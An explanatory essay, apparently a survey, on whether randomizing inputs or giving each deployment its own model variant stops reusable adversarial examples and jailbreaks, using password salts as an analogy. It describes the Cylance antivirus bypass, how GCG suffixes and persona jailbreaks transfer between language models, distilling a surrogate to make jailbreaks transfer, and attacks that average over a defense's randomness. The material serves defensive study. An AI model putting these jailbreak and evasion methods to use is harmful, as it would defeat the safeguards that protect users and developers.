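# Randomization and model diversity as defenses against reusable adversarial inputs

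## What does a salt do for a password, and what would do the same for a model?

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has built to make a machine-learning model fail. For models that classify things, the standard form is the adversarial example, which is an image, recording or file that the attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model misclassifies it. For images, the limit usually lets each pixel shift by a few brightness levels out of 256, which people rarely notice. For language models, the counterpart is the jailbreak, a prompt that makes the model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse.

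Finding an adversarial example or jailbreak takes effort, but the attacker often has to do it only once. Vendors tend to ship one model to all their customers, so an input that fools one copy fools every copy. It often fools similar models too, which researchers call transfer. A reusable adversarial input is an adversarial example or jailbreak that an attacker prepares once and then uses against many targets.

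Password systems had a similar problem in the 1970s, when an attacker could do one large computation and use the result against every account. Designers fixed this by adding a salt, a value unique to each account that makes work done on one account useless on another. Several defenses for machine learning aim for the same effect. They transform each input at random, combine several models, switch between models, or give each deployment its own variant. A variant is a model or configuration that does the same job with different weights (the numbers a model learns in training), different preprocessing or a different prompt.

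### What attackers know, and how researchers count their successes

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights and can calculate which small changes to an input will change the output most. An attacker with black-box access sees only outputs, but can query the target many times and adjust the input after each answer. The attacker can also build the input on a surrogate, a model they hold and attack in place of the target, and rely on the input transferring to the target.

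An attack is adaptive if its designer knew about the defense it would face. Tests with attacks that ignore the defense are weak evidence that the defense works, because a real attacker can usually find out how a product works. Password designers accepted this early. Morris and Thompson (1979) report in *Password Security*, a history of the UNIX password scheme, that they advertised their algorithm and invited people to attack it.

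Studies of attacks report a few standard measures. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, and attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their goal. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial inputs made on one model that also succeed on another. Some studies compute it over all such inputs and others only over those that worked on the first model, so a transfer rate is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were counted.

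### How one table opens many accounts

Early UNIX kept its users' passwords in a plain text file. Morris recalls the risk this posed on an older system at MIT, where a software error swapped two administrators' temporary files and, for a time, every terminal printed the password file at login. The remedy was to store only a hash of each password. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. At login, the system hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash.

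A thief who steals the file can still guess the passwords. Morris and Thompson gathered 3,289 real passwords and found that 86 percent were very short, made only of five or six letters, or present in dictionaries and lists of names. A dictionary search alone found about a third of the passwords in five minutes of computer time. Once the attacker has hashed a guess, comparing the hash with every entry in the file, and in files from many other installations, takes almost no extra computer time.

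In a small example with invented four-digit hashes, Ann and Ben have both chosen the password "dragon" and Cy has chosen "sunshine". The attacker has a list of three guesses.

| Guess | Hash without salt | With Ann's salt, 17 | With Ben's salt, 52 | With Cy's salt, 88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunshine | 4182 | 9035 | 2761 | 5940 |
| dragon | 7750 | 1204 | 6618 | 3377 |
| letmein | 3391 | 5527 | 8046 | 0719 |

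Without salts, the stolen file contains 7750, 7750 and 4182. The attacker computes the three hashes in the second column, looks up each entry and finds all three passwords. The same column works against any other system that uses this hash function, and the attacker could have computed it years before the theft. With salts, the system joins each user's salt to the password before hashing, and the file contains 1204, 6618 and 5940, with the salts 17, 52 and 88 beside them. The old column matches none of these hashes, so to try the whole list on everyone the attacker must compute nine new ones, three for each person. But an attacker who wants only Ann's password and has no precomputed hashes must compute three with or without salts.

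The gap widens with scale. Suppose the list holds a million guesses and the file a thousand accounts. At 1.25 milliseconds a guess, the speed that Morris and Thompson measured on a PDP-11/70 minicomputer, the unsalted file takes about 21 minutes and the salted one about two weeks. Ann's account alone takes at most 21 minutes with or without a salt. What protects Ann individually is a slower hash function or a better password, and even a slow hash has its limits: *Multi Instance Unrecoverability of iMHF Based Password Hashing*, a study of deliberately expensive hash functions, observes *Multi Instance Unrecoverability of iMHF Based Password Hashing*

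 to be a matter of total effort across many accounts, since an attacker can always find a common password by trying it.

Morris and Thompson used 12-bit salts, which can take 4,096 values. They noted that salting made it no harder to find one given password from scratch. But testing a guess against a large collection of passwords took 4,096 times as much work, and preparing a dictionary of hashes in advance became impractical.

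Such dictionaries are still used where the target does not vary. The common form is the rainbow table, which saves storage by keeping only the ends of long chains of hashes and recomputing the middle when needed. *Closing the Door on Net-NTLMv1* (Losby, 2026) announced that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, was publishing rainbow tables for an outdated Windows login protocol. The tables let anyone recover a key in under 12 hours on hardware that costs less than $600. They cover only one value of a number that should differ between logins, and they are useful because attackers can keep the number at that value.

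Farshim and Tessaro quantify these intuitions in *Password Hashing and Preprocessing*. An attacker has T guesses to recover the passwords of m accounts, each chosen independently from N equally likely passwords. Without salts, each guess counts against every account, so N guesses are enough to recover all m passwords, and the chance of doing so with T guesses is at most (T/N)^m. With distinct salts, each guess counts against only one account. The bound becomes (eT/(mN))^m, where e is about 2.718, so the number of guesses needed grows in proportion to m.

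If the attacker can also store S bits of information about the hash function in advance, the chance of recovering all m unsalted passwords becomes roughly (ST/(mN))^m, so each password takes about N/S guesses instead of N. For salted passwords, S drops out of the leading term if the number of possible salts, K, is large enough. One of the remaining terms is m²/K, which reflects the risk that two accounts receive the same salt. With a thousand accounts and 12-bit salts, that term is about 244, so the bound guarantees nothing, and about 120 pairs of accounts can be expected to share a salt. With 32-bit salts, the term falls to about 0.0002. Variation drawn from a short list therefore gives weak protection, and this also applies to any defense that rotates among a handful of models.

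### Salt, secret key and fresh randomness

Password systems use randomness for three separate purposes, all of which appear in *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Each account has its own salt, which may be public. The guidelines require salts to be at least 32 bits long and tell sites to store each salt with its hash. A thief who reads a salt can use it only to start guessing that one account's password.

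A secret key, also called a pepper, protects password hashes only while the attacker does not know it. NIST recommends adding a keyed step on top of the salted hash and storing the key separately, preferably in hardware-protected storage. It notes that guessing attacks on stolen hashes are impractical as long as the key stays secret, so a key protects even weak passwords, which a salt cannot do. But if one key covers all accounts, a single leak removes this protection from all of them. Salts are also still needed, because with a key alone, two users with the same password get the same hash.

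Per-query randomness changes with each use. One-time passcodes work this way. The user's device and the server share a long-lived key and combine it with a nonce, a value that changes at every login or follows a clock. The server knows the current nonce and accepts only the code that matches it, so a code that an eavesdropper copies is useless at the next login. A model, by contrast, must give an honest user a sensible answer whatever value the random draw takes, so the draw cannot change its behavior very much.

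### Where the machine-learning defenses fit

| Defense | What varies | When it changes | Nearest counterpart for passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random input transformation | Processing of the input, such as resizing or added noise | At every query | A fresh nonce |
| Ensemble | Nothing between customers, if all receive the same group of models | Never | A different hash function without a salt |
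| Moving target | Which model or configuration answers | Between queries or on a schedule | A nonce from a short list |
| Per-deployment variant | Weights, preprocessing or prompt | Once for each customer, device or installation | A salt, or a secret key if the defense fails once the attacker learns the variant |

Only the per-deployment variant closely resembles a salt. A random transformation changes with each query, but its distribution is the same in every deployment, so an attacker who knows the distribution can optimize against it. Expectation over transformation (EOT) optimizes the average result over the defense's random choices rather than the result of a single draw. The attacker can then use an input that succeeds on average against every customer.

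An ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models, may be harder to fool than a single model. But if every customer runs the same ensemble, an input that fools one copy will still fool the rest. A moving-target defense changes the model or configuration over time or between queries. How well this works depends on how many models or configurations it can switch between and how much they differ.

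Defenses that vary the model per deployment also differ in whether they depend on secrecy. Suppose a vendor gives each customer a model with its own random preprocessing. If an input made for one customer's model fails on the next customer's even when the attacker knows both settings, the preprocessing works something like a salt, because the attacker can still succeed but has to start over for each customer. If the defense fails once the settings leak, the preprocessing works like a key, and the vendor has to keep the settings secret.

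### Are two variants of a model unrelated?

Salting works because the hashes of one password under two salts are computationally unrelated. Knowing the hash of "dragon" under salt 17 doesn't make it any easier to compute its hash under salt 52. Farshim and Tessaro build this into their proof by treating the hash function as perfectly random, so that its output for each input is independent of its outputs for all others. Real hash functions only approximate this ideal, but they do so well enough that attackers of salted passwords resort to guessing.

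Varying a model would do what a salt does if an adversarial input built on one variant succeeded on another no more often than a random change of the same size. An attacker would then have to do the full work of building an attack for each variant.

There are two reasons to doubt that ordinary variants come near this. First, a hash function can scramble its input because the server only checks whether two hashes are equal, but variants of a model must all do the same job. If two image classifiers are each right on 95 percent of ordinary images, both must be right on at least 90 percent of them, so the classifiers are strongly related. Second, Ann's account has only one correct password, whereas a given image usually has many adversarial versions, and an attacker can search among them for one that fools several variants. Models could still agree on ordinary inputs and fail on different adversarial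 ones, so the transfer rate between variants has to be measured.

### The Cylance bypass: one model on every machine

A case from 2019 shows the risk of a shared model. CylancePROTECT was an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or benign. Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini looked for a way to fool it consistently. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* identifies them as executives of the Sydney firm Skylight Cyber.

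Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how Cylance's product turned each file into 7,000 numerical features and reduced these to one score, from −1000 for the most malicious files to +1000 for the most benign. A second component could override the score for a few dozen families of programs, including an online game. The researchers guessed that the developers had also retrained the main model to accept the game, and that the text strings inside it would now raise a file's score substantially. They appended strings from the game to a known hacking tool, and its score rose from −852 to 999. The tool still ran, because text at the end of a program file does not change what the program does.

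The same addition worked on other files. Skylight Cyber reports success with all ten of the most common malware samples of May 2019 and, in a wider test, with 340 of 384 malicious files (88.54 percent). The addition is close to a universal perturbation, a single change that causes errors when added to many different inputs, although it had to leave the malware working rather than stay small. The attack could therefore be reused across malicious files and across every installation that ran the same model.

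The researchers had nearly white-box access because the model came with the product. Cylance had encrypted the model file, but software that runs on a customer's computer has to be able to read its own model. The researchers could also feed files directly to the scoring code. In password terms, the vendor used one secret key for all customers and gave each of them a copy.

BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, first confirmed an issue that could bypass the product's anti-malware component. Three days after the disclosure, BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and described a technique that defeated one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability note, cites a reported success rate of about 85 percent and a rate of 50 percent from Cylance's internal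 tests. Nobody can reconcile the two rates without the vendor's test files, but at either rate an attacker would need little effort to find a working bypass, as the note concludes. As for the product's other components, Skylight had run several of its modified tools on machines with the product installed, and nothing stopped them.

BlackBerry repaired the model that its customers shared. It added checks against tampering to the part of the product that reads files, trained the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Uniformity helped here, because one automatic update could reach all customers. It is less clear how complete the repair was. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings but thought that the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering.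 In September, Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it could not verify whether BlackBerry had fixed the enterprise edition, as the company claimed. BlackBerry reported in *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) that it had asked SE Labs, an outside testing firm, to examine the latest version.

Skylight and the CERT Coordination Center both say the product already used an ensemble. This did not help because every customer had the same one. Separately trained models for each customer might have helped, but only if they had learned to treat different strings as signs of a safe file. If the bias came from the training files, as the researchers suspected, models trained on those same files could well have shared it.

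## Why does one adversarial input work on many models?

Every Cylance customer ran the same model, so one bypass worked against all of them. But adversarial inputs often also work on models that different people trained separately, and the reason for this is less obvious. It determines how much two variants must differ before an attacker has to start over for each one.

### Reuse across inputs and reuse across models

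An attacker can reuse one adversarial change on many inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues studied such changes for image classifiers in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017). The strings in the Cylance bypass were nearly universal in this sense.

An adversarial input transfers when it fools models other than the one it was made for. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) reported transfer between image classifiers. A change can transfer across models without working on other inputs, and vice versa. For example, an altered photo of one dog may fool ten classifiers even if the same change to a photo of another dog fools none of them.

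The best-known attack on language models combined both properties. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this attack, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG appends a short string, or suffix, to a request that the model would normally refuse. It then changes the suffix piece by piece, using the model's gradients to find changes that make a compliant answer more likely. Computing gradients requires white-box access, so the researchers optimized their suffixes on open models, over many harmful requests at once. The suffixes also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers could not see.

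Papers differ on how often adversarial prompts made on one model worked on others. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts made on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded more than 85 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45 percent on GPT-4 and Claude 1. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of around 24 percent for suffixes made on a Vicuna model, measured as a change in a harmfulness score on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. These results date from 2023, and the companies have since replaced all of the models tested.

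### Shared features and nearby boundaries

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to patterns that help predict an image's label but are easily altered. A classifier learns any pattern in its training images that helps predict the label, which can include faint textures that people do not notice. These patterns also help it classify new images, but a small change to an image can erase them or add the patterns of another class. Two models trained on similar images tend to learn the same patterns, so a change that fakes one of them misleads both models. The Cylance bypass fits this explanation because the game's strings probably predicted that a file was safe but were easy to copy.

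*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) examines the geometry of adversarial examples that work on more than one model. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, and its decision boundary is the border between them. An adversarial example is an image changed just enough to cross this boundary. If a second model's boundary lies close by, the same change may cross that one too.

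Suppose an image lies 2 units from one model's boundary and 2.5 units from another's, and the attacker moves it 4 units straight toward the first. If both boundaries are flat and the second is tilted by an angle θ relative to the first, the image moves 4 cos θ units toward the second. It crosses the second boundary when 4 cos θ is more than 2.5, so the attack works on both models if the tilt is less than about 51 degrees. At 90 degrees, the image gets no closer to the second boundary. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. So if adversarial images often transfer, the models' boundaries must be far better aligned than they would be by chance.

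Both accounts imply that retraining the same model from new random weights should give little protection, because the data and the useful patterns stay the same. Gupta and colleagues tested this by training ten copies of the image classifier ResNet18 to about 95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The researchers then optimized a single change to 20 images of one class to make classifiers assign them to another chosen class. They optimized it on one, three, five or seven copies and tried it on the rest.

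The attack succeeded about as often on the remaining copies as on the attacked ones, or slightly less often. Loosening the limit on the size of the change strengthened the attack on the attacked copies but did not improve transfer. Even the tightest limit, 0.25, allowed large changes, since it is a quarter of the full brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about changes too small for people to notice.

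### Different internals, same function

Two networks can process an input in quite different ways internally and still share every adversarial example. Gupta and colleagues prove this for a simple network that first turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and then takes a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Suppose a network represents an input x internally as a list of numbers φ(x) and outputs the weighted sum w · φ(x). A second network uses different internal coordinates, with the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel in its weighted sum, which is therefore also w · φ(x). The two networks give the same output for every input, so any change to the input does the same harm to both.

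An attacker who can add a change δ directly to the internal numbers gets a very different result. The change shifts the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation and δ is the most harmful change for the first network, the second network's output is as likely to move in the opposite direction as in the intended one. The effect on the second network is typically about √(2/(πH)) times as large as on the first. For H = 4,096, the size of the representation in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this is about 1.2 percent.

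A random rotation would therefore act much like a salt against an attacker who edits a model's internals, but it does nothing against one who submits inputs, which is usually all an attacker can do to someone else's model.

Experiments on trained networks gave similar results. When Gupta and colleagues optimized changes at inner layers of the ten image classifiers, the attacks worked on the targeted copies but transferred much less often. Changes at the first layer transferred most, possibly because the copies had diverged least there. For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are blocks of trainable numbers fed into the model where word representations would normally go. A soft prompt that jailbroke one model usually had no effect on others unless the models' representations were already closely aligned.

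### Similar language models share jailbreaks

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured how much a jailbreak's transfer from one model to another depends on the two models. They used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model received 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, and answered each prompt ten times, for a total of about two million answers. A separate language model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

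A prompt's strength on a model is its average score over the ten answers, and the prompt counts as a success if its best score is at least 0.5. For nearly one in five prompts, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1, so a study that samples only one answer per prompt may record a failure to transfer where a second try would have worked.

The researchers measured how similar the models are using 10,000 harmless instructions, so that the result would not depend on safety training. For each instruction, they found the 100 others that each model represents most similarly. They then divided the number of these neighbors that two models share by the number that appear on either model's list. If two models share 44 of 100 neighbors for every instruction, their similarity is 44/156, or 0.28. By chance, they would share about one per instruction.

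This measure compares which inputs each model treats as alike, so it does not change if one model's representation is rotated. Two networks that differ only by a rotation, as in the proof by Gupta and colleagues, would have a similarity of 1. Similar representations can therefore predict the transfer of prompts even when prompts transfer between networks with different internal coordinates.

Angell and colleagues measured how well a prompt's strength on a source model predicted its success on a target model, for each of the 380 ordered pairs of models. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a prompt that did not. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success no better than chance. When they averaged the two directions for each pair, no pair of highly similar models had a low value. Pairs with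 low similarity varied widely, and strong jailbreaks still transferred between some of them. Similarity and AUROC were much more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

However, the AUROC does not measure how often prompts transfer. It can be high even if nearly every prompt fails on the target, as long as the few that succeed were strong on the source.

To test whether similarity causes transfer, the researchers then made two models more similar. They trained one model, the student, to imitate the target model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, which is called distillation. They also trained the student on 5,120 examples of its own refusals so that it would keep its safeguards. They never asked the target model anything harmful.

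They did this for three pairs of models from different families. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model imitated a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbors in 100 to about 59. In the other two pairs, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the student became more successful on the target, at every cutoff for "strong" from 0.5 to 0.9. New GCG suffixes optimized on the student also transferred better after distillation. Distilling one Llama model into another had almost no effect on similarity, probably because models in the same family already share training data or derive from each other.

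The experiment covers only three pairs, one training setting and one type of optimized attack, but it tests cause and effect directly. A real attacker could also run the procedure, since all of the paper's experiments together took less than two weeks on one server with eight GPUs. A vendor would struggle to detect the preparation by looking for harmful requests, because the attacker does not need to send any.

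How often a jailbreak transfers also depends on its type. A later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that prompts asking a model to adopt a persona transferred far more often than prompts that hide the request in a cipher. The researchers' explanation is that prompts in natural language exploit what models have in common, while ciphers exploit the quirks of particular models.

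Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that several open models have a "refusal direction" in their internal activations. Adding it makes a model refuse even harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the transfer of GCG suffixes depends on how strongly the request alone activates this direction, how far the suffix pushes the model away from it, and how large the suffix's other effects on the activations are. Similarity in meaning between prompts predicted little. If safety training tends to give different models a similar refusal mechanism, a suffix that suppresses it in one model has a fair chance of suppressing it in others.

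### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

The most substantial contrary evidence comes from vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Such a model typically has an encoder that turns the image into numbers, a language model that writes the answer, and a connector that translates between the two. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) experimented with more than 40 of these models, optimizing images to make a model comply with harmful requests.

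Every image jailbroke the model it was optimized for within 500 optimization steps, and each was universal for that model, meaning that it worked for many different requests. But the images had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared an encoder or language model with the target. The researchers also optimized single images against eight models at once, which took about as many steps as attacking one. These images jailbroke all eight models but failed on every model outside the group.

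To find out when transfer would appear, the researchers tested models that were almost identical. The attacked model scored about 87.5 percent on a measure of how harmful and helpful its answers were.

| How the target differed from the attacked model | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Additional training data, same starting weights | About 15% | 40–60% |
| Three passes through the same training data instead of one | About 30% | About 40% |
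| Training in two stages instead of one, same starting weights | Not stated | No transfer |

Simultaneously attacking eight models closely related to the target brought the score close to the maximum, except when the target was the model trained in two stages, first the connector alone and then the connector together with the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that how the image enters the language model is probably critical to transfer.

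Gupta and colleagues, two of whom were on the earlier team, developed this into an explanation. A language model normally takes text as input, but an image reaches it through the connector and acts more like a direct edit to its internal numbers. If each connector uses its own coordinates, an image optimized for one should fail on another, just as internal edits fail to transfer between rotated networks.

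The researchers tested this on 16 models from the earlier study's main suite. They optimized GCG text suffixes, rather than images, on two models at a time and tried them on the other 14. Success on those 14 ranged from 0 to 100 percent. It tended to be higher when a model's language model was from the same family as those of the two used for optimization, while sharing an image encoder made little or no difference. The researchers could also make image jailbreaks transfer, but only between models whose connectors produced closely aligned representations. Models that differ enough to stop image jailbreaks from transferring may therefore still be vulnerable to the same text jailbreaks.

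Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested another reason for the failures. A 20-token suffix has roughly 10^100 possible values, while one of their images has about 10^2,000,000. With so many possible images, an optimizer may find changes that work only on the attacked models. This would explain why eight models were as easy to attack as one, but it cannot be the full explanation, because the ResNet18 attacks could also change thousands of pixel values and those changes still transferred.

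The failures do not prove that image jailbreaks cannot transfer. Rando and colleagues (2024) also found no transfer, but Niu and colleagues (2024) claim some success between open models in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*. Schaeffer and colleagues say that study differs from theirs in key ways, and that a better optimization method might have changed their own results.

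### Which differences between variants should matter?

New random weights alone are unlikely to work as a salt. They did little to protect the image classifiers, and a retrained connector that blocks image jailbreaks would not stop attacks through text. Changing a model's internal coordinates is even less useful because the model still responds to every input in the same way.

Different training data or a different architecture should help more, but only to the extent that it makes the variants rely on different patterns in the input. Differences in size or brand don't reliably predict this. Cai and colleagues generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts on three models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, and ran them on six small models with between 125 million and 1 billion parameters. Transfer rates varied, but the researchers could still build a filter that used the small models' unsafe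 answers to tell malicious prompts from benign ones.

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) compares 82 models from 24 providers by their answers to the same questions. Models that gave similar answers, even to harmless questions, tended to be similarly easy to jailbreak. Protective prompts worked better when borrowed from the model with the most similar answers than from one by the same provider, and prompts optimized on three models were enough to cover all 82. The researchers did not test whether individual jailbreaks transfer between the models. Still, a buyer who picks models from several vendors may be getting less variety than expected.

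The practical test is therefore to measure how often attacks transfer between the variants, with several attempts per input and through every channel the product accepts. Angell and colleagues found that every highly similar pair of models they examined shared jailbreaks, as did some dissimilar pairs. A high similarity score is thus a reason to reject a set of variants, but a low score doesn't show that the set is safe. Variants fine-tuned from one base model are likely to start out very similar, whereas some ensemble defenses train their members specifically for low transfer.

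Even if a surrogate model differs substantially from the target, an attacker can reduce the difference by training the surrogate on the target's answers. In the distillation experiments, this took 52,000 harmless instructions and one pass of training for each target. If every customer had a sufficiently different variant, an attacker might have to repeat this work for each customer, as a salt is supposed to ensure. But one surrogate may be similar enough to several variants to work for all of them, which the distillation experiments did not test.

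## Does randomly transforming each input stop an attack prepared in advance?

Training a sufficiently different model for each customer is expensive, so several research groups tried the cheaper approach of keeping one model and randomly changing each input before or while the model processes it. An attacker can prepare an image against the model but can't know which random change the defense will apply when the image arrives. If the image works under only a few of the possible changes, it should rarely succeed.

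### Resizing, quilting and pruning

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proposed the simplest of these defenses in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*. Their classifiers take photos of 299 × 299 pixels. The defense picks a random whole number r from 299 to 330 and resizes the photo to r × r pixels. It then places the resized photo at a random position in a 331 × 331 square, fills the rest of the square with zeros and passes the result to the unmodified classifier. A photo of size r can go in (332 − r)² positions, which is 1,089 for the smallest size and 4 for the largest. In total, there are 12,528 combinations of size and position.

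The researchers tested this on 5,000 photos that all their classifiers labeled correctly, taken from ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes. With the random steps added, accuracy on the unaltered photos stayed between 97.3 and 99.3 percent, so honest users would lose little accuracy. The defense needs no retraining and almost no extra computation.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) compared five transformations in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. Two of them, JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels, are not random, but the other three are. Cropping takes 30 random squares from the image, enlarges each one and averages the classifier's predictions. Total variance minimization keeps a random half of the pixels and builds the smoothest image that roughly matches them, which tends to remove small local changes. Quilting rebuilds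 the image from 5 × 5 patches of clean photos. For each patch of the incoming image, it finds the ten most similar patches in a database of a million and picks one at random, so the result contains none of the pixels the attacker altered.

In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) put the randomness inside the network instead. Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, its activations. The defense draws from this list repeatedly, picking each activation with probability proportional to its size. It sets activations that are never drawn to zero and scales up the rest so that each activation's expected value stays the same.

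Suppose a layer has the activations 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the defense makes four draws. The largest activation has a 40 percent chance of being picked at each draw, so the defense keeps it with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 0.87, and divides it by 0.87 when it does. It keeps the smallest with probability 0.34. Since the defense usually keeps large activations, it works on a trained network without retraining. Dhillon and colleagues took the idea from game theory, where a player whose opponent knows their strategy often does best to choose moves at random.

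### Why a prepared image often fails

The effect of an adversarial change depends on how precisely its pattern lines up with the network's calculations. Suppose part of a network multiplies four neighboring pixels by 1, −1, 1 and −1 and adds the results. If the attacker can change each pixel's brightness by up to 4 levels, the most harmful change is +4, −4, +4, −4, which raises the sum by 16. If the defense then moves the picture one pixel to the right, the same four positions carry changes of 0, +4, −4 and +4, which lower the sum by 12 instead.

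Real classifiers tolerate shifts better than this, but Xie and colleagues found that a shift of a single pixel can still defeat an attack. They enlarged photos to 330 × 330 pixels, which leaves four possible positions in the 331 × 331 square, and used DeepFool to attack three of the positions together. DeepFool repeatedly adjusts an image, searching for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The classifier Inception-v3 had an accuracy of 0.9 percent on the attacked images in those three positions and 97.2 percent in the fourth.

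Part of the reason is that DeepFool searches for the smallest change, which leaves each image barely on the wrong side of the boundary, where a slight disturbance can push it back. A single-step attack computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the full permitted amount. It is cruder but often moves the image further past the boundary. The table gives the accuracy of Inception-v3 under three attacks. The last one, by Carlini and Wagner, is stronger and also tries to keep the change small.

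| Attack | Without the defense | With the defense, attack made on the undefended model | With the defense, attack made on 21 fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, up to 10 brightness levels | 33.0% | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 81.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 62.9% |

In the middle column, the attacker doesn't know about the defense, and the defense looks excellent against the two iterative attacks. In the last column, the attacker knows about the defense and tries to fool the classifier on 21 chosen patterns at once. Xie and colleagues ran this second test on 500 photos because it took so much computation. In this test, the single-step attack did about as much damage as it did to the undefended classifier.

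Oddly, the single-step attack worked best, although it was the crudest. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists this as one sign that a defense has made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. The comparison isn't clean, since the single-step attack was allowed a fairly large change while the others looked for small ones. But this is also a reason to doubt the high accuracies in the table, because a real attacker can use the whole permitted change and take many steps.

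The defense also did well in a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, where the organizers ran every defense on images generated by 156 attacks. Xie's team combined the defense with adversarial training, which trains a model to label adversarial examples correctly. Their entry scored 0.924 and took second place among 107 teams, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) also records. The same kind of adversarial training alone scored 0.773 and came 56th.

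Xie and colleagues recognized that an attacker who considered all 12,528 patterns would be stronger. They dismissed such an attack as "computationally impossible" and thought the search might never converge.

### Attacking the average

Expectation over transformation (EOT) lets an attacker target the average result instead of working through the patterns one by one. It appeared some months before the defense.

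Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) developed EOT in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make physical objects that fool a classifier. Someone who prints such an object can't control the angle, distance or lighting of the photos taken of it, so the researchers treated these as random transformations and searched for a surface pattern that would work across them. They 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 photos, something else incorrect in 16 and correctly in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labeled an espresso in 59 of 100 photos and correctly in 10.

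A camera's viewpoint and a defense's random resizing pose the same mathematical problem. Let x be the original image, y its correct label and δ the attacker's change. The defense draws a transformation t from a distribution T and applies it before the classifier f. The loss L is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the δ that maximizes

J(δ) = E[ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ], with t drawn from T,

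while keeping every pixel's change within the limit ε. E stands for the expected value, which is the average over the defense's random choices.

To improve δ step by step, the attacker needs the gradient of J, which shows how the average loss responds to each pixel. If the defense picks transformation t₁ with probability p₁, t₂ with probability p₂ and so on, J is a weighted sum:

J(δ) = p₁L₁(δ) + p₂L₂(δ) + …

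where Lₖ is the loss under transformation tₖ. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

∇J(δ) = p₁∇L₁(δ) + p₂∇L₂(δ) + … = E[∇L].

The gradient of the expected loss is therefore the expected gradient of the loss, and this also holds for continuous distributions under mild conditions. The attacker can estimate it as a pollster estimates an average, by drawing n transformations from T, computing the gradient for each and taking the mean:

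∇J(δ) ≈ (1/n)(∇L₁ + … + ∇Lₙ), with fresh draws at every step.

The error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, whether the defense has 21 patterns or 12,528. Errors from different steps also partly cancel. An attack with 1,000 steps and ten draws per step computes 10,000 gradients, while one that used every pattern at every step would need about 12.5 million. Xie and colleagues were therefore wrong to think the attack impossible. The derivation doesn't depend on x being an image, so averaging also threatens defenses that randomize a language model's prompt.

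### A worked example with two transformations

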